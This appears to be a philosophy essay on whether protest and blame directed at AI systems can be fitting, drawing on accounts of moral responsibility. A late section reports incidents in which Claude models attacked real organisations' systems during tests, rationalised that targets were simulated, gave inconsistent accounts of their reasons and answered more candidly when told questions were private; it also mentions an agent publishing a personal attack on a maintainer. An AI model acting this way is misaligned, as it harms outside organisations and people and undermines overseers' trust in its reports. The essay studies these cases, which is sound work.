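Altehenger and Menges describe protest as a way to stand up for oneself or others and to put on record that what happened was unacceptable. The target does not have to understand the protest, answer it or change. Their examples include Smith's slaveholders and a cruel dictator who will never hear of the protest.

They argue that the same goes for the car, whose driving expresses objectionable priorities. By protesting, pedestrians make clear that these priorities are unacceptable, and show themselves and the people around them that they care about their own safety.

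A woman who has to jump out of the car's way at a crossing might shout that it has no right to treat her like that, and a man at the bus stop might agree. She would have stood up for herself, and someone would have acknowledged that she deserved better. The cleaner got the same acknowledgement from her colleagues after the manager had walked out.

This surely does her some good. But the dictator and the slaveholders, like Talbert's camp guards, are poor comparisons for AI systems because they could all understand a moral complaint. Altehenger and Menges have also borrowed only what Smith and Talbert say about the audience for protest. Smith also requires the blamer to judge that her target is blameworthy, and Talbert requires the target to have judged that the victim's interests don't count.

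The woman can't leave these requirements aside as easily as a philosopher can. If she blames the car in Smith's sense, she believes it is blameworthy, and if it isn't, she gets the benefits of protest by believing something false. She might instead do as Edlich recommends and object to what happened without judging whether the car is blameworthy. But then the benefits don't come from blaming the car, so they give her no reason to blame it.

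The villagers who thought that a widow's curse had killed their cattle also got these benefits from blaming her. They stood up for the owners, showed one another what they valued and discussed right and wrong at length. Altehenger and Menges can reply that the harm and unfairness to the widow easily outweighed whatever reason these benefits gave the villagers to blame her. They think this kind of objection may not apply to blaming a machine.

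### Blame that cannot hurt

Altehenger and Menges accept that, intuitively, blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. They point out that philosophers often explain this on moral grounds. Blame, especially open blame, tends to hurt its target, and it is unfair to hurt someone who isn't responsible for the wrong. If blame can't harm a machine, this explanation gives no reason not to blame one. So even if no AI system is ever blameworthy, the good that blame does might justify blaming one.

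This argument depends on their view that harming something requires at least causing it bad experiences, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or lowering its quality of life. They think that present and near-future AI systems probably have no conscious experiences. They are sympathetic to the idea that such systems have desires, but see no reason to think that blame generally frustrates those desires, as it does most people's. They also find it far from clear what it would mean for an AI system to have interests or a quality of life. They admit that this reasoning is sketchy and do not deny that AI systems may have moral status.

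The point about interests is the weakest. If nobody can say what a machine's interests would be, nobody can say that blame does not affect them. The point about desires also fits awkwardly with Altehenger and Menges's claim that blame could improve a machine's behaviour. Suppose engineers respond to complaints by making the car put pedestrians first. If the car really had a desire to get home quickly, it will now satisfy that desire less often. Altehenger and Menges could say that the engineers did this and the blame only prompted them. But when a human butler loses his job because of complaints, people usually count that as a way blame has hurt him.

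Even if blame can't harm a machine, it can be wrong in other ways. If a man silently resents a colleague for eating his lunch, which he actually left on the train, his resentment is mistaken. This is so even if she never finds out and he treats her no differently, so that he hasn't harmed her. In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), Babushkina argues that blaming robots violates the rational constraints on attitudes such as blame and resentment, and is also morally wrong in itself. Showing that blame can't harm a robot wouldn't rebut the charge of irrationality, and it would rebut the moral charge only if the wrong consists in harming the robot.

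How much it matters that blame does no harm also depends on what responsibility is. Hieronymi (2018), in *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You*, describes a widespread view on which being responsible for something means deserving certain consequences because of it. Blame is one of these consequences, which makes it natural to ask whom it hurts. She has come to find something "askew" in this view. If resentment is a response to someone's attitude, as she says of her own resentment of the chauvinist, then what matters is whether he has that attitude. If he didn't, resenting him would be a mistake even if it didn't hurt him.

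### A reason to protest and a fitting protest

Altehenger and Menges limit their claim in a note, where they say that blame is "fully appropriate" only if it is fitting and deserved as well as permissible all things considered. They give the example of a child who isn't fully blameworthy. Blaming the child may sometimes be permissible, perhaps because it has good consequences, but that doesn't make the blame fitting. If AI systems can't be blameworthy, this argument applies to blaming the car in much the same way.

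Altehenger and Menges hope for more than this. They cite List's view that nothing in principle prevents an AI system from being a morally responsible agent, and in later work with Peter Schulte they argue that the behaviour of AI systems can manifest quality of will. But the argument from functions neither depends on these claims nor supports them.

Usefulness can't make protest fitting, just as Strawson said it can't make blame fitting. If someone offered a thousand pounds to anyone who resented the moon, people would have a reason to try, but resenting it would still not be fitting. This matters for defenders of protest accounts because they have usually wanted to show that protest against an unreachable wrongdoer is fitting, not merely that it makes victims feel better.

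The gap is easy to miss because philosophers speak of a pro tanto reason in both cases. The comfort the woman gets from the man at the bus stop gives her a pro tanto reason to shout at the car. If the car's conduct merited protest, that would also give her a pro tanto reason to shout, even if the street were empty and shouting did her no good.

### Flanigan on hopeless protest

Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, offers an account of fitting protest that doesn't depend on what the protest achieves. Flanigan starts with a puzzle about self-defence. A woman who has no chance of stopping a much stronger attacker may surely still punch or scratch him. But the usual principles of self-defence allow her to harm him only if this is necessary to avert the attack. Since her punch won't avert it, those principles seem to make it gratuitous.

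Some philosophers, including Daniel Statman and Helen Frowe, reply that the victim is defending her honour or moral standing. Flanigan objects that people generally think nobody can lose their moral standing, so it is unclear how the victim could be entitled to defend it by force. It is also unclear how much force she may use. If the threat to her standing is minor, it can't justify seriously injuring the attacker. If it is grave, almost every ordinary assault is worse than people have supposed, because it threatens the victim's standing as well as her body, and victims may use more force in response than most people think.

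Flanigan's own answer is that the woman is protesting. She rejects what the attacker is doing to her, and sometimes only a blow can express her rejection adequately. Her protest is justified because it is the fitting response to a serious wrong that she can't avert. Flanigan's main example is Frederick Douglass, who fought back against the "slave breaker" Covey and told him he meant to resist, "come what might". Douglass won the fight, but on Flanigan's view he would have been just as justified if he had lost.

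Flanigan discusses political cases in *Radical Protest and Moral Justification*, a 2025 essay on the Blog of the APA. The members of the White Rose gave out anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942 and died for it. Having realised that the Nazis meant to kill them all, people in the Warsaw ghetto chose to fight in 1943, though they would almost certainly die fighting. Flanigan thinks critics of radical protest are too quick to ask what it achieved, and should first ask what the protesters said and whether they said it well.

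Altehenger and Menges, by contrast, count the good that protest does for protesters and bystanders in its favour. Flanigan, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, criticises Boxill for giving too much weight to one such benefit, the evidence of their self-respect that victims get from protesting. Someone who protests on another person's behalf can't normally give her that evidence, and a victim who is already sure of her worth doesn't need it, but protest may still be called for in both cases.

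For Flanigan, fitting protest must be rightly directed, proportionate and adequate to the wrong. A schoolboy, Loren, kicks the bully Chet in the shin, knowing that this will only enrage him. The kick is rightly directed because Chet is responsible for the bullying, whereas a kick at Chet's younger sister would not be. It also seems proportionate, though stabbing Chet's hand with a sharp pencil might be too much. Adequacy sets a lower limit. Just as a mumbled "thank you" may be too little for a great kindness, a quiet "no" may be too little for months of bullying. Loren has no duty to do more, but a kick may be the fitting response.

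### The three conditions at the crossing

Futility is no obstacle to the woman's protest. She probably can't stop the car from doing the same thing tomorrow, but Loren can't stop Chet either. Proportionality isn't much of a problem either, because risking someone's life to save a few minutes is serious and a shout is a mild response. Even kicking the door might be proportionate, though the car's owner would have to pay for the damage.

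Adequacy is less straightforward. A kick communicates more to Chet than a word does, partly because it hurts. If nothing the woman does can hurt the car, it is hard to see how a kick could communicate more to it than a shout. A kick could communicate more to the people at the bus stop, but if their understanding is what counts, she might protest more adequately by writing to a newspaper or standing outside the manufacturer's office with a placard, neither of which requires her to address the car.

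The main difficulty is whether a protest can be directed at an AI system. In the paper on futile resistance, Flanigan holds that a protest is fitting only if the protester directs it at the person or collective responsible for the wrong. "Shouting into the void is not fitting protest", although it may be cathartic. Flanigan writes in a note that speaking to wrongdoers who refuse to listen is still different from speaking to nobody, and that perhaps all that matters is that they could listen. Flanigan asks what the point would be if an offender couldn't hear the message. Chet could listen to Loren, but the car can't listen to the woman in the sense that matters, even if its microphones pick up her words.

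This doesn't refute Smith or Talbert, because Flanigan explicitly sets aside views on which the message is for the victim or for society. The requirement also seems too strict. Dead people can't listen either, so it would imply that the Bristol crowd's protest against Colston himself could not have been fitting.

A weaker requirement is more plausible. In the paper on violent protest, Flanigan says that protesters direct their protest at the agent they think has "responsible control" over the situation, but need not address it to that agent. So the woman could direct her protest at the car and address it to the man at the bus stop. The car would still need responsible control over what it did to her. It controls its own brakes, but it ranks speed above her safety because of how its makers designed or trained it. Protest against it may still be fitting, since Chet didn't choose his troubled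 home life and it is fitting for Loren to protest against him. But Loren is rejecting Chet's disregard for him, and whether a car can show disregard for anyone is a separate question.

Flanigan draws a related contrast using Strawson's objective attitude. Someone who throws a grenade to stop an attacker is doing much the same as someone who throws one to derail a runaway railcar, since both are only trying to prevent harm. Someone who protests against an attacker, however, treats him as someone she can quarrel with. If a self-driving car is like the railcar, people have good reason to stop it but no reason to quarrel with it.

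The woman could avoid the problem by directing her protest at the manufacturer. Altehenger and Menges agree that it may sometimes be better to blame only the designer or the company, but add that sometimes no human is at fault, or the person at fault isn't there when the victim needs support. This may be a good reason for the man at the bus stop to speak up at once, but it doesn't make the car the right target for what he says.

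### Anger that nobody can answer

Protesting against something that can't reply may seem to avoid a conflict that arises when people blame one another angrily. Wang thinks that protest and moral dialogue then demand opposite things of the blamer. For a real dialogue, the blamer must treat the other person as a "peer of moral dialogue", which means that if he were as well informed as she is and still denied that he had done wrong, she would suspend her judgment and her anger, at least for the moment. Otherwise, she is only trying to teach or persuade him. But if she would give up her anger as soon as he disagreed, she isn't really standing up for herself, and her protest is a pretence.

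Wang argues that she could not solve the problem by treating him as only slightly less reliable than herself. Informed disagreement is common in such quarrels, so she would often stay angry through it, which is bad for dialogue. She would also have to become much less confident in her anger each time, which is bad for protest. Wang suggests that people might instead protest without anger, keep protest and dialogue as separate practices, or treat blame as a process with different stages.

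Wang may be asking too much of dialogue. When Emma tries to defend her joke about Miss Bates, Mr Knightley doesn't suspend his judgment, yet they seem to be having a real conversation. Wang could reply that Knightley is teaching her, or that she isn't as well informed as he is until he reminds her how poor Miss Bates has become. But many good conversations about wrongdoing are partly lessons. There is probably some tension between staying angry and listening to the person who caused the anger, though it needn't be as sharp as Wang thinks.

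The woman doesn't have to choose between staying angry at the car and hearing it out, because the car can't deny that it did wrong. But this tension disappears only because her blame lacks one of the functions that blame normally has, which doesn't make her protest any more fitting.

It also makes her protest harder to correct. Suppose the car swerved towards her to avoid hitting a cyclist. A human driver could have told her so, but with the car she will find out only if somebody examines its records and explains them to her.

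If an engineer does this, the tension may return. Altehenger and Menges expect blame of machines to start conversations among people, and count this as a benefit in addition to protest. For the woman's conversation with the engineer to be the kind of dialogue Wang describes, she would have to be ready to put her anger aside if he knew as much as she did and still thought the car had done nothing wrong, but to keep protesting, she would have to hold on to it. The conflict could be milder here, because Wang's argument is about the blamer and the person she blames, and the woman may not blame the engineer for anything. Still, angry blame may not provide both protest and dialogue at the same time.

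Unlike the car, many AI systems can talk. A chatbot that has given someone dangerous advice can discuss the advice, offer reasons for it and produce an apology. Altehenger and Menges doubted that systems like ChatGPT could explain how they had reached their decisions, and found it unclear whether such systems could ask for forgiveness. If the user treats the chatbot as a peer in Wang's sense, she faces the same conflict as she would with a person. If she thinks its apology is only text that looks like an apology, she isn't having a moral dialogue with it, however long they talk.

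## Whether an AI system can do the kind of wrong that protest answers

On Smith's and Talbert's accounts, people can protest against a wrongdoer who never apologises, so a user need not decide whether a chatbot's apology is genuine. She does need to decide whether the chatbot did anything that calls for an apology. A storm can do more damage to a house than a burglar, but it implies nothing about the owner's moral standing, so the owner has nothing to protest against. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong depends partly on whether Tommy is a human, a giraffe or a strong gust of wind.

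Smith requires conduct that contains a false claim about somebody's standing, and a target who can sensibly be asked for a justification. Talbert requires a broadly rational target who knows that he is hurting someone and acts on a judgment that her interests don't count. Neither requires the target to be human. Whether an AI system could meet these conditions depends on the system. People use the term "AI" for systems as different as a self-driving car whose brakes fail, a car that has learnt to put speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, and an agent, built on a language model, that writes down its reasons as it works.

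### A car whose brakes fail

Suppose a self-driving car detects a woman on a crossing and signals its brakes in good time, but the brakes fail and the car hits her. If she says that she blames the brakes, she probably means only that they caused her injury. In *Causal Blame*, Chislenko calls this causal blame, the kind people direct at a dead battery. Smith and Talbert can agree that the woman has no reason to protest against the car, because its behaviour doesn't express a view of her. The same would be true of a man who was pushed into her.

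Chislenko argues that causal blame is often hard to tell apart from the blame people direct at one another. In one of his examples, a forensic expert blames a car's brakes for a crash, her supervisor blames the driver for braking late, and an office worker angrily agrees with the supervisor. The office worker may be angry with the driver, or she may merely think that the driver caused the crash and be angry with the expert about something else. She might not know which. Chislenko doesn't discuss AI, but the same doubt arises when a man says that he blames an algorithm for the loss of his job. His saying so doesn't show that he is protesting against the algorithm, or that it did anything he could protest against.

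Chislenko's idea that blaming someone involves attending to them as a cause may explain why anger at a machine can feel much like anger at a person. The woman may lie awake thinking about the car's part in her injury, just as she would about a driver's. But she could also brood over a faulty brake, so her attention doesn't show that anything wronged her.

He also observes that learning about someone's history can weaken blame, even in people who still think that person was the main cause of what happened. Anger at a machine may fade in the same way when an engineer explains how the company trained it. That doesn't show the anger was a mistake, since anger at people fades like this too.

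### A car that puts speed first

The car that nearly hit the woman at the other crossing had working brakes. It drove as it did because it ranks speed above pedestrians' safety. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that such a ranking can amount to a lack of good will.

Altehenger and colleagues begin with a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. In a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road. Travis can't drive round him, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. In a parallel case, Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to make a profit, and does so. Travis is plainly ruthless, and they ask what could justify saying this of him but not of Tesber.

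They rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that to care about something is to desire it for its own sake. On this theory, someone is blameworthy if a desire for something bad explains what he did, or if the lack of a desire for something good explains it. Altehenger and colleagues therefore need to show three things:

1. Tesber can have desires of this kind.
2. It has no desire to avoid killing people.
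3. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.

For the first step, they go through four theories of desire. On the simplest, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit. If real beliefs required language, as a critic might say, babies and most animals would have no desires either. A related theory identifies desires with states whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a designer or a learning process can give a state that function.

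Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory ties desire to learning. When Louis dances with Ella and steps back at the right moment, she smiles. If her smile makes him more likely to take that step again, this effect on his learning is part of what it is for him to want people to smile at him. Reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, also strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. Only the fourth theory poses a serious problem, because it holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at it. Altehenger and colleagues reply only that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so nobody can rule out that a machine has them.

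The second step follows from the description of the case, since profit is the only thing Tesber desires for its own sake when it is on the road. The third is harder, because an absence explains something only in some cases. A lack of rain may explain why crops failed, because the rains could easily have come. We can't explain the failure by saying that aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would have saved the crops. Similarly, programmers could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learnt one. A toddler or a dog could not easily have acquired such a sophisticated desire, which is how Altehenger and colleagues avoid blaming them.

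They limit their conclusion to attributability. It is correct to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, but this does not license punishment or any other harsh treatment. The disapproval does not involve resentment either, though they think it can serve as a protest.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots resemble manipulated people, because engineers give robots their goals. Altehenger and colleagues answer that if evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to penalise him, but he would still be ruthless. Their answer seems right for the limited sense of blame they have in mind.

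The step about what could easily have happened is less convincing. Talbert blames Mr Potter although a better attitude was hardly within Potter's reach. If blame required the missing concern to be within easy reach, a psychopath might escape blame while a taxi would not, simply because engineers can alter a taxi's goals more easily than anyone can alter a psychopath's. Altehenger and colleagues don't want this result, since they cite philosophers who think psychopaths are blameworthy in the same sense. They would have to say that concern for others is more within a psychopath's reach than a dog's.

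Smith and Talbert ground quality of will in judgments about what there is reason to do. Altehenger and colleagues set such theories aside because they don't want to claim that machines make these judgments, though they add that a machine that did would be blameworthy on those theories too. So their argument, if it works, shows that Tesber lacks good will. A protest account also needs Tesber's conduct to imply something about the man's standing, and the argument doesn't show this, because having no desire to spare someone isn't the same as judging that his death doesn't matter.

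Smith and Talbert can't easily fill the gap by adopting the theory of desire. They hold that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, so they would then have to say that Tesber is responsible in every sense. Altehenger and colleagues themselves regard that combination of views as implausible.

The car at the crossing may be a slightly better target for protest than Tesber, because it gives pedestrians' safety some weight. Tesber gives the man's safety none, and so resembles Psychlops, the creature that only wants to eat. If the car has learnt to accept a small extra risk of hitting someone to save two minutes, it has, in a sense, taken the woman's safety into account and discounted it. But this weighting affects only how the car drives, so the car probably lacks the breadth of judgment that Talbert found missing in a wild animal.

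### Reasons for thinking that machines show nobody disregard

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, concludes that AI systems are exempt from every kind of responsibility, at least for now. He thinks they don't care about anything, and that any values they stand for belong to the people who designed and deployed them. They can't be answerable, because they can explain an output in technical terms but can't justify it. And they can't show poor regard for anyone, because they can't weigh other people's interests. His example is a phone that crashes just as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes. The owner may well be angry about missing the offer, but it would be absurd to want revenge on the phone.

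Altehenger and colleagues can answer the point about designers, since they think something can be ruthless regardless of where its ruthlessness came from. The point about regard matters most for protest accounts. The car does weigh something, so Tollon would have to say that trading a risk of collision against two minutes isn't weighing a pedestrian's interests. That is plausible for a car, which may represent her as little more than a moving obstacle, but less obvious for a system that can describe what being run over would do to her life. Tollon was writing in 2022, before companies had built agents on today's language models.

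Semler considers language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, and argues that existing ones have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. If that is right, the system only behaves as if it ranked the woman's interests, and she has no actual ranking to resent. But Semler also distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that can be responsible for doing so. A machine that could do wrong without being responsible would fit Edlich's idea of protest well, because the woman could object to a real wrong without blaming anybody. Semler thinks existing systems have neither kind of agency, but could in principle achieve both without being conscious.

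Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms have no desires and no quality of will because they can't feel pleasure or pain. But in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a sophisticated enough AI system could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it isn't conscious. Someone could accept Antill's view and still deny that a machine can wrong anyone. Antill is mainly interested in whether people owe such systems moral concern, and love is a poor guide to resentment, since some kinds of love are compatible with Strawson's objective attitude.

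### An agent that writes down its reasons

Suppose a landlord uses an agent built on a language model to schedule repairs. In January a tenant reports that her heating has failed. The agent puts the repair off until April and writes in its log that she is eighty and will be cold, but that her discomfort is no reason to exceed the spending target. The log contains the kind of judgment Talbert looks for, in which the harm to her is mentioned and dismissed. The agent can also discuss medicine, law and how old people feel in winter, so it doesn't seem to lack breadth. If the tenant reads the log, she will find a claim about how much she counts, which she can challenge in the way Smith describes.

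A parrot can repeat an insult without insulting anyone. Similarly, when an AI agent logs reasons for postponing a tenant's repair, the log expresses disregard for the tenant only if those reasons led the agent to postpone it. The agent might have decided on some other basis and then written the kind of sentence such logs usually contain.

Elizabeth Cargile Williams takes a position between treating a machine as a person and treating it as a thing. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Cargile Williams describes being incensed by supermarket checkouts that imply a customer may be stealing, and disturbed by how true ChatGPT could sound without any concern for truth. These reactions seem to go beyond Strawson's objective attitude, because they respond to patterns of value that machines express. On this view, ChatGPT can communicate ill will or indifference even if it has neither.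 Cargile Williams therefore suggests a stance in which people can appraise a machine morally, and be somewhat personally involved with it, without holding it fully responsible.

Cargile Williams holds that resentment proper belongs to relationships in which both parties can reason with each other and can contest and shape the expectations that bind them. Machines can't yet do this. Talbert would probably see this requirement as another form of the demand for a reply, and ask why George Bailey's complaint should depend on whether Mr Potter could ever negotiate with him.

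A protest theorist could still argue that if an agent has no part in deciding what tenants may expect of one another and of their landlords, its log carries too little weight to threaten the tenant's standing, just as the claims of Hieronymi's small children do. The agent's decisions affect what tenants come to expect, but that doesn't mean it helps set moral standards, since a river that floods every winter also affects what people expect.

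Cargile Williams wrote in February 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Current models can argue about a rule at length, propose exceptions to it and object to an instruction. Cargile Williams also asked for understanding, consistency and embodied experience. Researchers can test at least consistency, and one recent investigation has done so in detail.

### Four break-ins

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July Anthropic had said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily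 on what the models said they believed. It judged that they had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real.

The incidents differ in ways that matter for protest. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the name matched that of the fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model resembles a removal man who empties the wrong house because the name on the gate is right. He should have checked, but he may not have dismissed the owner's interests.

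Claude Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. It kept writing that its environment was a simulation, but when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they took 79% of it as a sign of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers strengthened the evidence, it became more likely to admit that it might be doing real harm, but its behavior didn't clearly improve. It gave up its plan of attack only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

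If Mythos 5 took everything around it for a simulation, it has much the same excuse as the people in Talbert's example who unwittingly walk on plants, and its conduct implied nothing about the people whose systems it entered. But a driver who doesn't want to slow down, and so tells himself that the shape in the road is probably a plastic bag, has at best a weak excuse, because his willingness to take the risk shows how little he cares about anyone who might be there. If Mythos 5 is like this driver, the people it affected have something to protest.

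Anthropic's verdict of recklessness doesn't settle which comparison is right. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. People who call a driver reckless usually mean that he disregarded a risk to others, but Anthropic's definition describes a pattern of behaviour, so Tollon and Semler could accept the verdict without conceding that the models disregarded anyone.

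Altehenger and colleagues could say that Mythos 5 lacked a strong enough desire to avoid harming outsiders. They would also want to know whether it could easily have had one. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This suggests that a less dangerous version was achievable, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world.

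Another experiment makes it harder to attribute any settled desire to the model. When researchers reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of the replays. When it had already taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues an action because it has already been doing it. People get carried away too, but such momentum looks less like a low opinion of other people's interests than Travis's choice does.

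### What evidence could settle

Anthropic also compared what Mythos 5 wrote with the output of a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can produce unfounded claims. When the output described the model as building a justification for continuing, it might have reflected only the text, since the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated.

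If better evidence of this kind showed that the model represented the outsiders as real people whom it might harm, and that this made no difference to what it chose, Talbert's case for protest would be much stronger. If the evidence showed that the model represented them only as parts of a simulation, he should excuse the model.

Smith would want to know whether the reasons a model gives when questioned are the ones it acted on. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to insisting that it was in a simulation, and in 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm if the researchers described their question as private. Evasive people contradict themselves in these ways too, so the contradictions don't prove that the model had no reasons, but they make its account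 of them unreliable.

For Altehenger and colleagues, the most useful finding would be a goal that stays the same across many tasks and explains a system's behavior in all of them. Tollon might reconsider if a system, without being told to, gave more weight to people's interests the more they had at stake. Evidence that a system has real mental states would remove one of Semler's objections, but Semler also requires it to be responsive to moral reasons. None of this would satisfy Véliz unless it also showed that the system could feel.

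No amount of evidence would settle all of the disagreement. Engineers may know exactly how much weight a car gives to a pedestrian's safety, and philosophers can still disagree about whether giving it so little weight amounts to judging that she doesn't matter. The factual questions are much more open for language-model agents, because researchers have only begun to find out how far the agents' stated reasons explain what they do. The case for protest is therefore stronger for these agents than for cars, but it depends on the answers to those questions.

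### Making sense of the harm

People harmed by AI systems have to respond before anyone settles these questions. Andrew Rebera, in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), argues that victims make sense of what happened partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more. If a woman learns that the man who knocked her down had slipped on ice, she stops resenting him and sees her fall as an accident. If an AI system hurt her, she may not know whether to keep resenting it. Rebera thinks this uncertainty can cause a second harm.

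In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define hermeneutic harm as the emotional pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of an event in one's life. They mention Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in South Africa under apartheid. She told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that her family wanted to forgive but didn't know whom to forgive.

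When nobody is behind a harm, victims can sometimes see it as bad luck. When an agent caused it, Rebera and colleagues think that victims need to understand the agent's motives. The woman hit by the car when its brakes failed can call it bad luck. The tenant is in a worse position, because she has what looks like a motive in writing and can't tell whether it is one. More information doesn't always help. In one of their examples, a bank's AI system refuses a business owner a loan, and the bank sends her a huge data file that she can't read. The bank's technical staff then explain many of the factors that the system considered, but can't tell her how much particular parts of her application mattered.

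This is a good reason to care whether machines can wrong people, but it doesn't show that they can. Rebera and colleagues say that an account's truth matters less for making sense of an event than whether it is coherent and fits what the victim already believes. The tenant might find peace by deciding that the agent despised her, or by deciding that it is incapable of contempt. At most one of these beliefs is true, and her protest against the agent is fitting only if the agent disregarded her.

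### When the model answers back

Current models do reply to criticism. One of the four incidents involved an unreleased research model that had concluded it was inside a replica of the internet. When Anthropic's researchers told it that it had explained away the evidence against this, it conceded at least part of the criticism in every answer and all of it in 60% of them. In one answer, it said it would correct its notes.

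Defenders of the communicative account have to decide whether a reply like this counts as uptake. Macnamara would ask whether the model can feel guilt. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, says protest accounts have the same call-and-response structure as communicative ones, which would give protest theorists the same problem. But Smith thinks blame can seek acknowledgment from the community alone, and Talbert doesn't require acknowledgment from anyone, so both can decide whether protest against the model is fitting without settling whether its reply counts as uptake.

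Protest theorists should still pay attention to the reply, because it may help show whether the model is a proper target of protest. If a model admits that it is harming someone and then stops, that is some evidence that the person's interests can guide what it does. The research model gave more ambiguous evidence. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers it indicated that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it was doing. A person who behaved this way would be a familiar kind of wrongdoer, but in a language model the behavior might mean only that what it says about harming people has little influence on what it does.

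## Whether protest aimed at a machine lets the people behind it escape

A woman who can't tell whether an AI system disregarded her may protest against it anyway, since a machine probably has no feelings to hurt. But her protest could do harm if it made her forget the company that built the machine.

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr notes that some public figures have begun to imply that AI is itself responsible for what it produces. He thinks they forget that AI is a tool built by people with their own interests, often corporate ones. He warns that the more human people take these systems to be, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

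Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, calls a similar escape "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. His example involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib. Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him. The agent's owner later wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, saying that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. This is a poor excuse, because the owner had decided how much oversight the agent would have.

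Schiavi argues against making AI systems legal persons, but people can protest against an AI system without making it one. A protest could still distract people from the system's owner, just as legal personhood could.

### Three replies

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may let "the real culprit" off too easily. They reply that they have defended only a pro tanto reason to blame machines, which this danger may outweigh. They add that sometimes no human being or company is at fault. When one is, they argue, blaming the machine may still be worth the risk if the victim needs support before anyone can reach the culprit.

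One of their examples is a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who tells the robot off lets the customers it keeps waiting know that he is on their side, though the robot's designer may be in another country.

But the diner could also tell the customers that this is a disgrace, or call the manager, without blaming the robot. The reply about blameless humans also has a practical weakness, because bystanders usually can't tell whether anyone at a company was at fault, and they may never find out if they settle for blaming the machine. The first reply is sound, but it doesn't show how often blaming machines protects people. Psychologists and legal researchers have some evidence about that.

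### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, each judging two of four stories. In one, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a voice cloned from a woman's online videos. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data after the server's manager ignored two emails recommending backups. The others concern a leaked manuscript and a harmful diet plan.

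Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one story. Including people who passed only one check, 74 participants gave 97 verdicts that assigned the AI some fault. When the AI was excluded, the victim, the user or both received a larger share of the fault in 71 of these verdicts (73%), so the AI's share did not simply go to the company.

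Some of this is arithmetic, as three participants who began with identical verdicts show:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second verdict, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second verdict, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Participant C assigned the company less fault than at the start. Counting only shifts like participant C's reduces the figure from 73% to 27%.

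These results weaken the hope that companies will answer for their machines once people stop blaming the machines, because many participants blamed the user or the victim instead. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a rule that would let a victim recover the full award from any careless deployer or user who can pay. They admit that the rule wouldn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

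The experiment doesn't refute Wasserziehr, though. Every participant began with the AI on the list, so nobody knows how much fault they would have given the company if the AI had not been listed. Some participants also reasoned as he fears. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another drew the opposite conclusion in the second round, writing that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

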